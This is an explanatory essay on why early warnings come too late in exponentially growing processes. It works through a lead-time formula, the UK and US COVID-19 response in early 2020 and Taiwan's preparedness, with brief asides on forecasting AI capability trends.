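# Why Warning Signs in Fast-Compounding Processes Arrive Too Late to Act On

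## Lead time in a process that doubles

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each equal period of time. It takes as long to go from one to two as from a million to two million, and that fixed interval is its doubling time. Savings at compound interest grow exponentially for as long as the rate holds, and epidemics, bacteria, newly arrived species and some measures of technological progress do so for a while. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the doubling time, so money growing at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years.

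An early warning is an observation that comes soon enough for people to prevent or limit a harm. Exponential growth makes such warnings hard to get because the quantity stays too small to notice for most of its history, then passes through all the levels that matter in its last few doublings. The difficulty varies widely, depending on how early someone can see the process, how fast it doubles and how long a response takes. A short formula connects these three factors.

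### The pond and the formula

The usual illustration is a French children's riddle, which appears in *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. A water lily doubles in size every day and, left alone, will cover a pond in 30 days and choke everything else living there. The owner decides to wait until it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to act.

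An owner who looks more carefully gets more warning, though less than one might expect. When the lilies cover 10 percent of the pond, 3.3 days remain, and when they cover 1 percent, 6.6 days remain. At 0.01 percent, which is one square metre of leaves on a one-hectare pond, the owner has 13.3 days, and more than half of the month has already passed.

To generalise, let V be the level at which the process becomes visible and D the level after which action fails. A process that starts from V and doubles every T days reaches V × 2^(t/T) after t days. Set that equal to D, take logarithms to base 2 (which count how many doublings separate two levels), and the result is the lead time, the time between a sign becoming visible and the point after which action no longer prevents the harm:

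lead time = T × log₂(D/V)

D usually comes before the harm itself, at the point where the problem outgrows the means of stopping it. If the owner's boat and rake can clear at most a quarter of the pond, D is 25 percent, and noticing the lilies at 1 percent leaves 4.6 days to act instead of the 6.6 days until they cover the pond. D is also the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because the surest way to find it is to pass it.

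### Subtracting the response

The response delay is the time from a sign becoming visible to an action taking effect. It consists of the time needed to report the sign, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and wait for results. The usable margin is the lead time minus the response delay. If the margin is negative, even an accurate warning comes too late.

It is easy to leave out the wait for a measure's effect to show, which in an epidemic can be the longest part of the lead time. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every 3 days before governments imposed distancing, and that an intervention typically took at least 9 days to affect the case counts. By their estimates, an infected person took about 5 days to develop symptoms and, in the UK, about 5 more to reach hospital, where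 many countries did most of their testing. The test result took further time. Nine days is three doublings, so the count could grow eightfold before the effect of a working measure became visible.

Here is a full response with those two figures in it. The other durations are invented, but not extravagant.

| Part of the response | Days | Growth meanwhile (3-day doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the sign | 2 | 1.6-fold |
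| Deciding | 7 | 5-fold |
| Carrying out the decision | 3 | 2-fold |
| Waiting for results | 9 | 8-fold |
| Whole response | 21 | 128-fold |

If the sign becomes visible at a thousandth of D, the lead time is about 30 days and the usable margin is about 9 days. If it becomes visible only at a hundredth of D, the lead time is just under 20 days and the margin is minus one day. The right-hand column shows that, with this response, the sign has to be visible before the process reaches 1/128 of the level at which action fails.

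In slower systems, the wait for results can last decades. *The Limits to Growth* uses a computer model to simulate a world that begins phasing out the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stops using it in 2000. The level of DDT in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after use begins to fall, and doesn't return to its 1970 value until 1995. A society that waits until it detects harm in fish before controlling DDT will therefore face considerably more harm than it had detected when it acted.

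### What buys time

Lead time grows only with the logarithm of a detector's sensitivity. Making an instrument ten times as sensitive lowers V by a factor of ten, which adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to the lead time. With a 3-day doubling time, that is about ten days. A further tenfold improvement, probably harder to achieve, adds only another ten days.

Raising D runs into the same logarithm. Pellis and colleagues point out that even the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity would have bought only 3 days. The chapter after *The Nature of Exponential Growth* has a slower example in chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the usage of the time, but only 95 if usage kept growing by 2.6 percent a year. Multiplying the reserves by five stretched the 95 years to 154. (The calculation assumes that demand never slows, so it is better as arithmetic than as a forecast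 about chromium.)

Halving the growth rate doubles the lead time, because the doubling time multiplies the whole expression. It also reduces growth during the response. Over the 21 days in the table, a process with a 6-day doubling time grows about 11-fold, compared with 128-fold at a 3-day doubling time. For a sign visible at a hundredth of D, halving the growth rate adds 20 days of lead time, while the tenfold better detector adds ten. The detector adds more whenever the sign now appears above a tenth of D. If people first notice the process at half of D, for example, only one doubling remains. Halving the growth rate then extends the warning from one of the original doubling times to two, while the better detector extends it to more than four.

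Each day cut from the response time adds a day to the margin. The benefit can be greater than the added days alone, because the problem is smaller when action starts. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, policy reacted to case counts that were either 14 days old, from hospital tests, or 2 days old, from rapid public testing. Using the newer counts reduced cumulative cases by 80 percent and the average level of restrictions needed by 6.7 percent.

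Whenever the usable margin is positive, there is a period in which acting is neither premature nor futile, and we can estimate its length. The saying that one can react to exponential change only "too early or too late" is therefore too strong as a general claim. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, includes the saying alongside the example of bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours. The saying does capture how the period for action looks to the people living through it, because the level is still low and a response proportionate to the future problem seems far too large for the present one.

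### Where the doubling time comes from

Growth of this kind usually goes in rounds. An infected person infects others, who infect others in turn. The time one round takes is the generation time, and the number of successors each member produces is what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, or R. The process grows if R is above one and dies out if it is below one. *If Anyone Builds It* uses nuclear fission to show that a small difference in R can decide between the two. Adding slightly more uranium raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just under one to just over one, and the reaction runs away instead of dying out, even though the underlying physics hasn't changed.

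R alone does not give the speed. As *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* puts it in more technical terms, the reproduction number describes spread per generation, and one needs the generation time to convert that into spread per day. The simplest conversion, which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives in a slightly different form, assumes that every generation takes the same time:

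doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(R)

Take a disease in which each case infects three others after 6 days. Log₂(3) is 1.58, so cases double every 3.8 days. If the generation time falls to 3 days, the doubling time halves to 1.9. To get the same acceleration from contagiousness alone, each case would have to infect nine people instead of three, because R also sits inside a logarithm. Faster rounds are therefore a more potent source of acceleration than more successors per round, and this holds whether a round is one infection leading to the next or one AI model helping to build its successor. (If rounds get shorter as the process advances, growth is faster than exponential and the lead-time formula gives too generous an answer.)

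Real generations vary in length, and the doubling time depends strongly on how those lengths are distributed. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general relation. With R at three and an average generation time of 6 days, the doubling time is 3.8 days if all generations are the same length. It drops to 2.1 days if the lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short intervals and a few very long ones, because the quick transmissions start new chains early and those chains come to dominate.

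Pellis and colleagues object to quoting R by itself because epidemics with the same R can grow at different speeds. An early estimate put R for COVID-19 at 2.2, based on a 7.4-day doubling time and long generation times taken from SARS. They show that an epidemic doubling every 3.5 days could also have an R of 2.2 if people passed the infection on sooner. Both epidemics need the same total reduction in transmission, but the faster one leaves less than half the time to achieve it.

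### The S-shaped curve

No process doubles forever. Lilies eventually cover the pond, and a virus runs out of people to infect. The logistic curve is the simplest description of growth that slows as it fills the available space. It is S-shaped, starting out nearly exponential and becoming steepest at the halfway mark, which is called the inflection point. The curve then flattens, which is called saturation.

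On a logistic curve, the odds (the share filled divided by the share still empty) double at regular intervals, although the share filled does not. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1 percent and even at 50 percent, so going from one to the other takes log₂(99), or 6.6, doublings of the odds. Going from 10 percent to 50 percent takes 3.2. Pure exponential growth would take 5.6 and 2.3 doublings, so the slowdown in logistic growth adds roughly one doubling time by the halfway mark.

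People who say that a trend will level off usually mean that it will do so below the point of harm, not that it will allow one extra doubling time. If they are right, the warning was a false alarm and there was no deadline. Whether they are right depends on the ceiling, and early data contain almost no information about it. The table shows three processes that start at 1 and initially grow at nearly the same rate. One has a ceiling of 1,000, another has a ceiling of 10,000, and the third has none.

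| Initial doubling times elapsed | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 891 | 4,503 | 8,192 |

If counts are off by 20 percent, which would be good accuracy in a real outbreak, an observer cannot tell the three processes apart until after the eighth row of doublings, when the smallest has already filled a fifth of its space. Even this example favors the observer, who knows that the curve is logistic and that its initial growth rate does not change.

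Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a standard epidemic model, with an added group for healthy people in confinement, to Spain's daily counts of active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. This period included the school closures of 11 March and the lockdown of 14 March. The model fitted the past data well, but its forecasts ranged from a curve that flattens to one that keeps growing exponentially. Confinement produced a peak in only 26 percent of the parameter sets compatible with the data. The actual peak came around 18 April. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, because some parameter sets did produce a peak and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the data ended.

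In Castro and colleagues' model, the curve bends in the same way whether confinement is strong enough to stop the epidemic or only strong enough to slow its exponential growth. The visible slowing in Spain by late March was therefore not enough to show that the lockdown was succeeding. Better reporting would not have solved the problem, because the forecasts still diverged when the model was fitted to error-free artificial data that it had generated itself. Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread* quoted an outside researcher who said that this unpredictability was not a new finding, though he thought it worth drawing attention to the uncertainties.

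Earlier outbreaks show the same pattern. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the analysis in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could identify three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Because mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, the turning point probably had to come before then, and the study found that fixing a plausible date in advance made the estimates converge. Knowing what the process will run out of can therefore provide information missing from the early curve, though perhaps not all of it. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites meningitis epidemics whose timing is highly predictable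 from the seasonal Harmattan winds but whose size is not.

Forecasts of AI progress have the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon, and it fitted an exponential to its data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote in February 2026. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so this implied a ceiling of about twice the mid-2025 level. Their S-curve came closer to the data points than METR's exponential did, but they concede that the comparison is unfair, because the S-curve has an extra parameter and they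 fitted it to the raw horizons, where the latest models dominate, while METR had fitted logarithms. They also built a more elaborate model, whose forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 before flattening out, so new data could hardly have distinguished the two forecasts in the first five months after publication.

Other measurements are evidence against a plateau. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster in 2024, when models trained to reason step by step arrived, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. Ge and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth to these models, but expect their contribution to level off unless another breakthrough follows.

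They offer the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and one part of their analysis shows how growth could continue past it. They treat overall capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. As one technology flattens, another takes off, so overall capability keeps growing, at a gradually falling rate, until the last one levels out. The saturation of one technology is therefore weak evidence that overall growth is about to end. That depends on whether another technology is about to take off, which can't be determined from past data on overall capability.

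### Three ways a warning fails

Sometimes the sign becomes visible too late because V is too close to D, or above it. The bacteria in the dish are the pure case, but this also happens in systems that people watch closely. Pellis and colleagues warn that after a government relaxes restrictions, new infections can build up unnoticed for several days while detected cases are still falling. Better detection is the obvious remedy, though the logarithm limits how much time it can add.

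A sign can also be visible but ambiguous, because the numbers are compatible with both a crisis and a nuisance. The bend in Spain's curve was ambiguous in this way, and so was the early growth of COVID-19. The most-cited early studies used doubling times of 5 to 7 days, roughly twice the 3 days that Pellis and colleagues later found across Europe. Overestimating the doubling time overestimates the lead time by the same proportion. If a response takes 21 days and the sign appears at a hundredth of D, a planner who assumes a 6-day doubling time will calculate a usable margin of almost 19 days, but with a 3-day doubling time there is none. Independent measurements help more than a more sensitive detector of the same kind, which helps only a little. Pellis and colleagues got their shorter estimate by comparing several countries and checking Italy's case counts against hospital and intensive-care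 admissions.

Sometimes the sign is clear and nobody acts on it. The owner of the lily pond, for example, may know exactly what the plant is doing and decide to wait. The time is then lost in making the decision, the only part of the response delay with no natural upper limit. Pellis and colleagues write that simple graphs made the fast growth of March 2020 plain, but that governments may be unwilling to act on results that have not passed peer review. The first journal they sent their own paper to took a month to review it, then rejected it as insufficiently novel. At the unconstrained rate, a month is ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. They had already presented the findings in person to the British government's modelling advisers, so the month did less damage in the UK than it might have. More evidence does little to fix this kind of failure. Agreeing in advance on a trigger, a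 measured level at which a stated action must follow, can remove most of the decision time from the response delay, and the formula gives a first estimate of where to set it.

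## COVID-19 in early 2020

In the United States and Britain, COVID-19 went from a handful of known cases to a national emergency in about three weeks, although health agencies in both countries had been looking for it since January. Later studies estimated how many people had the virus at each stage, so we can compare the cases officials knew about with the probable number of infections.

### What American officials could see

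The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January 2020. By 23 February, doctors had diagnosed 14 people, all of them travellers from China or members of their households, and another 39 among people the government had flown home (Schuchat, 2020, *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*). The outbreak appeared contained, so neither federal nor local authorities recommended limits on gatherings. In the last week of February, more than a million people went to Mardi Gras in Louisiana. A funeral in Albany, Georgia, drew just over a hundred people, and the small rural county around it later had one of the highest case rates in the country.

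The count was low partly because of who could get a test. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* that until 27 February, the testing criteria covered only close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently been to China, so a patient who had caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle did not qualify. Meanwhile, the main route into the country had changed. Air journeys from China fell by 86 percent between January and February, but 1.74 million travellers arrived from Europe's Schengen area in February, including 139,305 from Italy. By 21 April, airport staff had screened about 268,000 returning travellers, and testing had confirmed 14 cases among them.

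One monitoring system did not depend on the testing rules. Emergency departments at about 4,000 health care facilities send their records to public health agencies, which look for unusual numbers of patients with fever, cough or trouble breathing. Epidemiologists call this syndromic surveillance. In 14 counties that the epidemic reached early, it showed no substantial increase before 28 February. The virus had arrived in the influenza season, when waiting rooms are full of people with the same symptoms. Schuchat reports a survey from Santa Clara County, California, that gives a sense of the scale. At four urgent care centres between 5 and 14 March, 23 percent of patients with respiratory illness had influenza and about 8 percent had COVID-19. If that 8 percent had been doubling every 3 days, it would have been about 0.3 percent two weeks earlier, and nobody would notice 0.3 percent in the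 ordinary ups and downs of a winter. (This is one attraction of methods that don't rely on symptoms, such as testing sewage.)

The quiet in February also partly reflected how little the virus had spread. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman et al., 2020) combined the emergency-department records with three other kinds of evidence. Laboratories tested about 11,000 stored respiratory samples and found no positives from before 20 February. Genetic sequences from the Seattle area pointed to a single lineage, imported from China, that began circulating between 18 January and 9 February. Investigators later identified three early infections with no known source: two people in Santa Clara County who died in February, and someone aboard a cruise ship that left San Francisco on 11 February. The virus was therefore spreading in early February, but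 not widely. In the Seattle samples, the share testing positive rose from zero to 0.6 percent in the week beginning 21 February and 1.6 percent the following week.

A perfect detector would have found very little in January, and most of the delay in the United States came in February. On 26 February, US officials confirmed the country's first case with no link to travel, in a Californian who had been ill since 13 February.

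### What the counts missed

*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates the true number of infections with a model that simulates travellers moving between cities and infecting people where they land. The model was calibrated to the early cases that other countries imported from China. The paper estimates that surveillance had detected about 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States by 8 March (90 percent interval 1 to 35) and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe (4 to 90). Even at the upper ends of these wide intervals, surveillance missed more than nine infections in ten. By 14 March, with more testing, the estimates had risen to 17 in every 1,000 in the United States and 77 in Europe.

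Perkins and colleagues estimated infections from deaths, which are harder to miss. By 12 March the United States had reported 1,514 cases and 39 deaths from local transmission. They simulated chains of infection, fitted them to the 39 deaths, and got a median of 108,689 infections, with a 95 percent interval of 1,023 to 14 million. The low end is below the number of reported cases because the fit used only deaths. The interval is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless as a count, but the evidence for a large undercount is stronger. They put the probability that infections outnumbered reported cases at least tenfold at 82.5 percent. Their median also implies a detection rate close to that of Davis and colleagues, though both models assume similar contagiousness, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated methods.

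In the same simulations, even if nobody had caught the virus after 12 March, a median of 827 more people would have died from existing infections, 21 times the number of deaths reported by then.

These low detection rates were to a large extent failures of testing, but delay alone produces a gap of this kind. Suppose that every infection eventually appears in the statistics, exactly 14 days after it happens. Today's reports describe the epidemic of two weeks ago, which has since grown by a factor of 2^(14/T), where T is the doubling time in days. With a 5-day doubling time, there are 7 times as many infections as the reports show. With a 3-day doubling time there are 25 times as many, so a country that tested everyone would still have recorded only 4 percent of its infections. That is about the rate Davis and colleagues found for Europe. Explaining the American figure takes roughly another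 factor of four, from people who never got a test. Fourteen days may be somewhat long. Perkins and colleagues' model uses about 5 days from infection to symptoms and 6 from symptoms to report, and an 11-day lag gives factors of about 5 and 13.

The case count was a poor guide to the epidemic's speed as well as its size. Schuchat notes that US cases rose more than a thousandfold in three weeks from late February. They therefore doubled about every two days, faster than most estimates for the virus itself. Testing was expanding at the same time, so the count first understated the epidemic's size and then overstated its growth.

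Death counts allowed a better estimate of infections. On 24 February, WDG Public Health (2020), a local health unit in Ontario, noted that Iran had reported 12 deaths. If about 2 percent of confirmed cases die, 12 deaths imply some 600 infections, and those people must have caught the virus two to three weeks earlier. The unit concluded that Iran had several hundred unreported infections then and "many more now". With a 3-day doubling time, 600 infections become 15,000 in two weeks.

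County officials in the United States often had only one or two cases to reason from. In *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023) simulated 100,000 outbreaks for each of a range of reproduction numbers, assuming that one infection in ten gets reported. They then counted how often a self-sustaining epidemic was already under way when a given number of cases had been reported. The mean risk was between 7 and 28 percent for counties with no reported cases by 16 March, 71 percent for those with one, and above 99 percent for those with 11 or more. The model starts each outbreak from one infected person, and they concede that repeated arrivals from outside would lower the risk, because several reports could then come from separate small clusters. Still, the estimates predicted which counties would report more cases in the following week.

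They also calculated that, at the median reproduction number, a county had 3.4 weeks between its first reported case and its thousandth infection, but only 1.5 weeks if it waited for the tenth report. A response that takes three weeks, as in the earlier example, would finish about three days before the thousandth infection if it started at the first report, but more than a week after it if it started at the tenth. However, in roughly three out of ten counties, a response that started at the first case would have had no epidemic to stop.

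### Britain's doubling time

The British government took its advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and a modelling subgroup called SPI-M-O. On 3 February SPI-M-O (2020) could not tell whether isolating patients and tracing their contacts would contain outbreaks. A week later it saw a realistic probability that these methods would fail outside China. By 17 February its members disagreed about whether the virus was already spreading in the UK. It probably was, since Davis and colleagues estimate that the UK reached ten new infections a day around the end of January.

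On 2 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) called sustained transmission in the UK "highly likely". Three days later, SAGE learned of intensive-care patients who had neither travelled nor met anyone who had. It took this as a sign of community spread but concluded, according to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020), that there were no scientific grounds to move away from containment. On 10 March, members thought the country might have 5,000 to 10,000 cases in all, according to *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020).

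The estimates then rose quickly. On 13 March, SAGE acknowledged in *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) that the data behind its models were 5 to 7 days old and that there were more cases than it had believed. Community testing ended the same day to free capacity for hospitals. On 16 March, the minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) put new cases at 5,000 to 10,000 a day. Six days earlier, that range had been the estimate for the whole epidemic. SAGE now wanted more social distancing as soon as possible, and two days later, in *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), it added school closures. On 20 March, the modellers wrote in SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that they expected London to run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures started that day. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) records another meeting on 23 March, and the prime minister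 announced a lockdown that evening.

Here is the doubling time that the advisers were using over those seven weeks:

| Date in 2020 | Doubling time | Based on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 3–5 days | Hubei | SPI-M-O |
| 10 February | 3–5 days | Hubei | SPI-M-O |
| 2 March | 4–6 days | Wuhan | SPI-M-O |
| 16 March | 5–6 days | UK cases | *Sixteenth SAGE meeting* |
| 18 March | 5–7 days | Earlier assumption, kept | *SAGE 17 minutes* |
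| 20 March | 3–5 days | UK intensive care | SPI-M-O |
| 23 March | 3–4 days | UK intensive care | *SAGE 18 minutes* |

The February range was better than any estimate the advisers used in the first half of March. Pellis and colleagues presented their 3-day estimate to the modelling group on 20 March. They attribute the longer estimates to a literature dominated by early figures from China, which established groups had published in prominent journals and other researchers kept citing. A team at Public Health England had independently reached 3 days from English cases and deaths, and the consensus changed quickly because the two analyses agreed. Some advisers had already adopted shorter estimates. Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, reports that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave him 4.3 days as the new baseline on 17 March, the day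 before SAGE reaffirmed 5 to 7.

*UK predictions for SAGE* compared the doubling time assumed in Imperial College's influential Report 9 with data from Italy. Italy's full set of restrictions had so far only halved the epidemic's growth rate, lengthening the doubling time from under 3 days to about 5.5 or 6 days. Report 9 had assumed about the same doubling time for an epidemic with no restrictions, which was far too long.

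The error also made the UK seem further behind Italy than it was. On 10 March SAGE believed that the UK was 4 to 5 weeks behind. On 18 March it said 2 to 4 weeks, and on 20 March Pellis and colleagues showed that the gap was two weeks. If two epidemics follow the same curve, the gap between them stays constant, so the estimates shrank entirely because they were being corrected. British planners had two or three weeks less lead time than they had believed on 10 March.

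On 10 March SAGE suggested telling people with symptoms to stay at home once the country had seen 100 intensive-care cases, a trigger it expected the country to reach within ten days. But intensive-care admissions are a lagging indicator, one that moves only after the harm is under way, and SPI-M-O estimated that any measure would take 2 to 3 weeks to affect them. In two weeks, 100 cases become about 700 with a 5-day doubling time and about 2,500 with a 3-day doubling time. The government issued the advice from 13 March, apparently before the country reached the trigger, since SAGE counted 87 intensive-care cases on 17 March.

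The right answer was not obvious at the time. Even on 20 March, SPI-M-O thought that infections caught in hospitals might be making intensive care numbers grow faster than the wider epidemic.

### Exponential growth bias

SAGE's modellers knew how to extrapolate but had the wrong number to work with, whereas most people have trouble with extrapolation itself. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how far a compounding quantity will go. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1970 to 1974 and asked for an intuitive forecast for 1979. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach roughly 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Participants still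 made the error when they saw the series as a graph, when they had exponential growth explained to them beforehand, and when they dealt with growth processes in their daily work.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) looked for the bias in the United States in late March 2020, while cases were multiplying. In the first of three studies, participants saw the virus's spread as closer to a straight line than it was. In the other two, they gave some participants instructions on how to avoid this mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and expressed more support for social distancing than participants who received no instructions.

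Instruction helped in 2020 after failing in 1975, but the two studies judged it by different standards. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested whether it made forecasts accurate, while Lammers and colleagues counted it as a success if estimates rose and opinions shifted with them. Neither team tested ministers, and people who support restrictions in a survey may not stay at home. The bias probably made it harder to persuade people to accept early restrictions, but nobody knows how many days of delay it caused.

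### Deciding before the results were in

Once governments acted, visible results took about as long to appear as Pellis and colleagues had estimated. After Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March, confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about 9 days, rising eightfold. Confirmed cases in Italy followed much the same pattern after it closed its schools on 5 March. In Hubei, where the lockdown was far stricter, reported cases peaked about two weeks after it began.

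SAGE said in *SAGE 17 minutes* that reliable data on the measures already in place would take 2 to 3 weeks, and that pressure on hospitals was likely to be significant within the same period. The evidence on whether to do more would therefore arrive at the same time as the harm. On 20 March the government closed pubs and restaurants. Three days later Pellis and colleagues told the modelling group that projected demand for beds would probably exceed the health service's limits even with immediate intervention, so the government did not have time to wait and see what the closures had done.

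The lockdown announcement came 18 days after the 5 March report of intensive-care patients without travel links. At the unconstrained rate, 18 days allows six doublings, or a 64-fold increase, not counting the 9-day wait for results. Actual growth was lower because people had begun to change their behaviour. Faster diagnosis could have shortened the wait. Patients in Singapore reached hospital an average of 2.6 days after their symptoms began, compared with 5.1 days in the UK, a difference of nearly one doubling time.

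### If the measures had come a week earlier

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, tried to estimate how much harm the delay caused. They fitted a county-level transmission model to reported cases and deaths to estimate how fast the virus had spread in each place over time. They then reran the model with the same fall in transmission starting one week earlier. In that simulation, 32,335 fewer people died by 3 May, about half of the deaths reported by then.

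The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier leads to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, quotes the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, putting the reduction at 48 percent. Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, fitted a model of transmission in the community and in care homes to several kinds of regional data. They estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, also a reduction of 23,000. The 95 percent interval for the second number runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could be as small as about 10,000 or as large as about 33,000.

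Critics often object that such models credit governments with changes people made on their own, and there is evidence for this. SAGE noted on 13 March that some people were distancing without instructions, and by the weekend before the lockdown the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had fallen by 80 to 90 percent. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) reconstructed the dates of infection from the dates of death, making as few assumptions about transmission as possible, and concluded that fatal infections were probably already declining before the full lockdown. Knock and colleagues, by contrast, found that only the lockdown brought the reproduction number consistently below one.

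The English estimate of a 48 percent reduction in deaths suggests that the modelling already allows for a good deal of earlier slowing, because it corresponds to infections roughly doubling in the week before 23 March. If they had still been doubling every 3 days, they would have grown fivefold that week, and locking down a week sooner would have prevented about 80 percent of the deaths. The transport system had emptied partly in response to the government, which had advised against unnecessary contact on 16 March and closed the pubs on the 20th. On 23 March SAGE was still unsure whether people were keeping apart enough to protect the hospitals, since visits to shops had fallen less than transport use and visits to London's parks had tripled.

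*Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Amuedo-Dorantes, Kaushal and Muchow, 2020) compared death rates across 3,117 US counties between 15 February and 23 April 2020, without using an epidemic model. It measured how soon each county came under a stay-at-home order or closed non-essential businesses, relative to the first time its infections doubled within a day. Each day earlier that these measures began was associated with a 2.4 percent lower death rate. The association held after controlling for testing and for how far residents travelled, as measured from their phones. Compounded over a week, the difference is about 16 percent, a third of what the models give.

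Much of this gap arises because the studies ask different questions. Pei and colleagues shifted the entire fall in transmission a week earlier, whether it was caused by orders, advice, fear or the news from Italy. The county comparison isolates the timing of legal orders while the rest of the country behaves as it did. It also stops in April, before many of the first wave's deaths. The smaller number is probably more relevant to a mayor deciding whether to sign an order on Monday or a week later. The larger one is more relevant to estimating the effect of a week of general inattention across a country, though it depends on the assumption that people would have responded as strongly a week earlier, with fewer deaths in the news. The county study gives some reason to doubt that, since earlier orders had less effect in Republican counties, where scepticism about restrictions was more common.

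The dispute over the lockdown itself affects the value of early warning less than one might expect. The Inquiry also found that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. This finding is more plausible if Wood is right that infections were falling before 23 March. The Inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was a mistake, arguing that by then the governments had clear advice and no acceptable alternative, but it holds them responsible for reaching that point.

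The Inquiry attributes the delay partly to poor visibility, because limited testing left ministers unaware of how far the virus had spread, and partly to misleading assurances from the health department that the country was well prepared. Hallett called February a "lost month". Events in the autumn suggest that visibility was not the main problem. By then Britain had much more testing and a recent example of what the virus could do, but the Inquiry found that England again acted too weakly and too late. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later, on 23 October. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly, and according to the Inquiry, its cases grew more gradually and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

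### Taiwan

Taiwan began responding to COVID-19 before it had any cases. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) describes how officials began boarding flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the World Health Organization received news of an unexplained pneumonia in the city, to check passengers for fever and pneumonia before they got off. In late January the government linked its national health insurance records to its immigration records so that doctors could see where a patient had travelled when they opened the patient's file. Taiwan reported seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

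Most of what made Taiwan's early response possible was in place before the virus appeared. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, which hit the island hard, Taiwan set up a national command centre for outbreaks, with authority across ministries. Its single health insurance system already held records on nearly everyone. Officials therefore did not have to settle who was in charge or build a database while infections were doubling, and they treated the pneumonia report as sufficient reason to start. In terms of the lead-time formula, Taiwan acted on a sign that was visible before local spread and removed most of the decision time from the response delay. Being an island also helped, because there were few points of entry to watch.

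Countries that locked down at a low case count still needed a way to find the remaining infections. Pellis and colleagues, writing at the end of March 2020, hoped that India and South Africa had improved their chances of containment by locking down with 434 and 927 known cases, respectively. The lockdowns gave both countries more time, but infections kept spreading, and both had large epidemics later that year.

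## Testing sewage for unknown outbreaks

Many infected people shed virus in their faeces or urine, including some who never feel ill enough to see a doctor. A sample from a sewage works can therefore contain traces of an outbreak that no clinic has noticed. In the lead-time formula, testing sewage lowers V, the level at which the process becomes visible. It also works when patients' symptoms resemble those of other winter infections. That resemblance hid COVID-19 in American emergency-department records until the end of February 2020.

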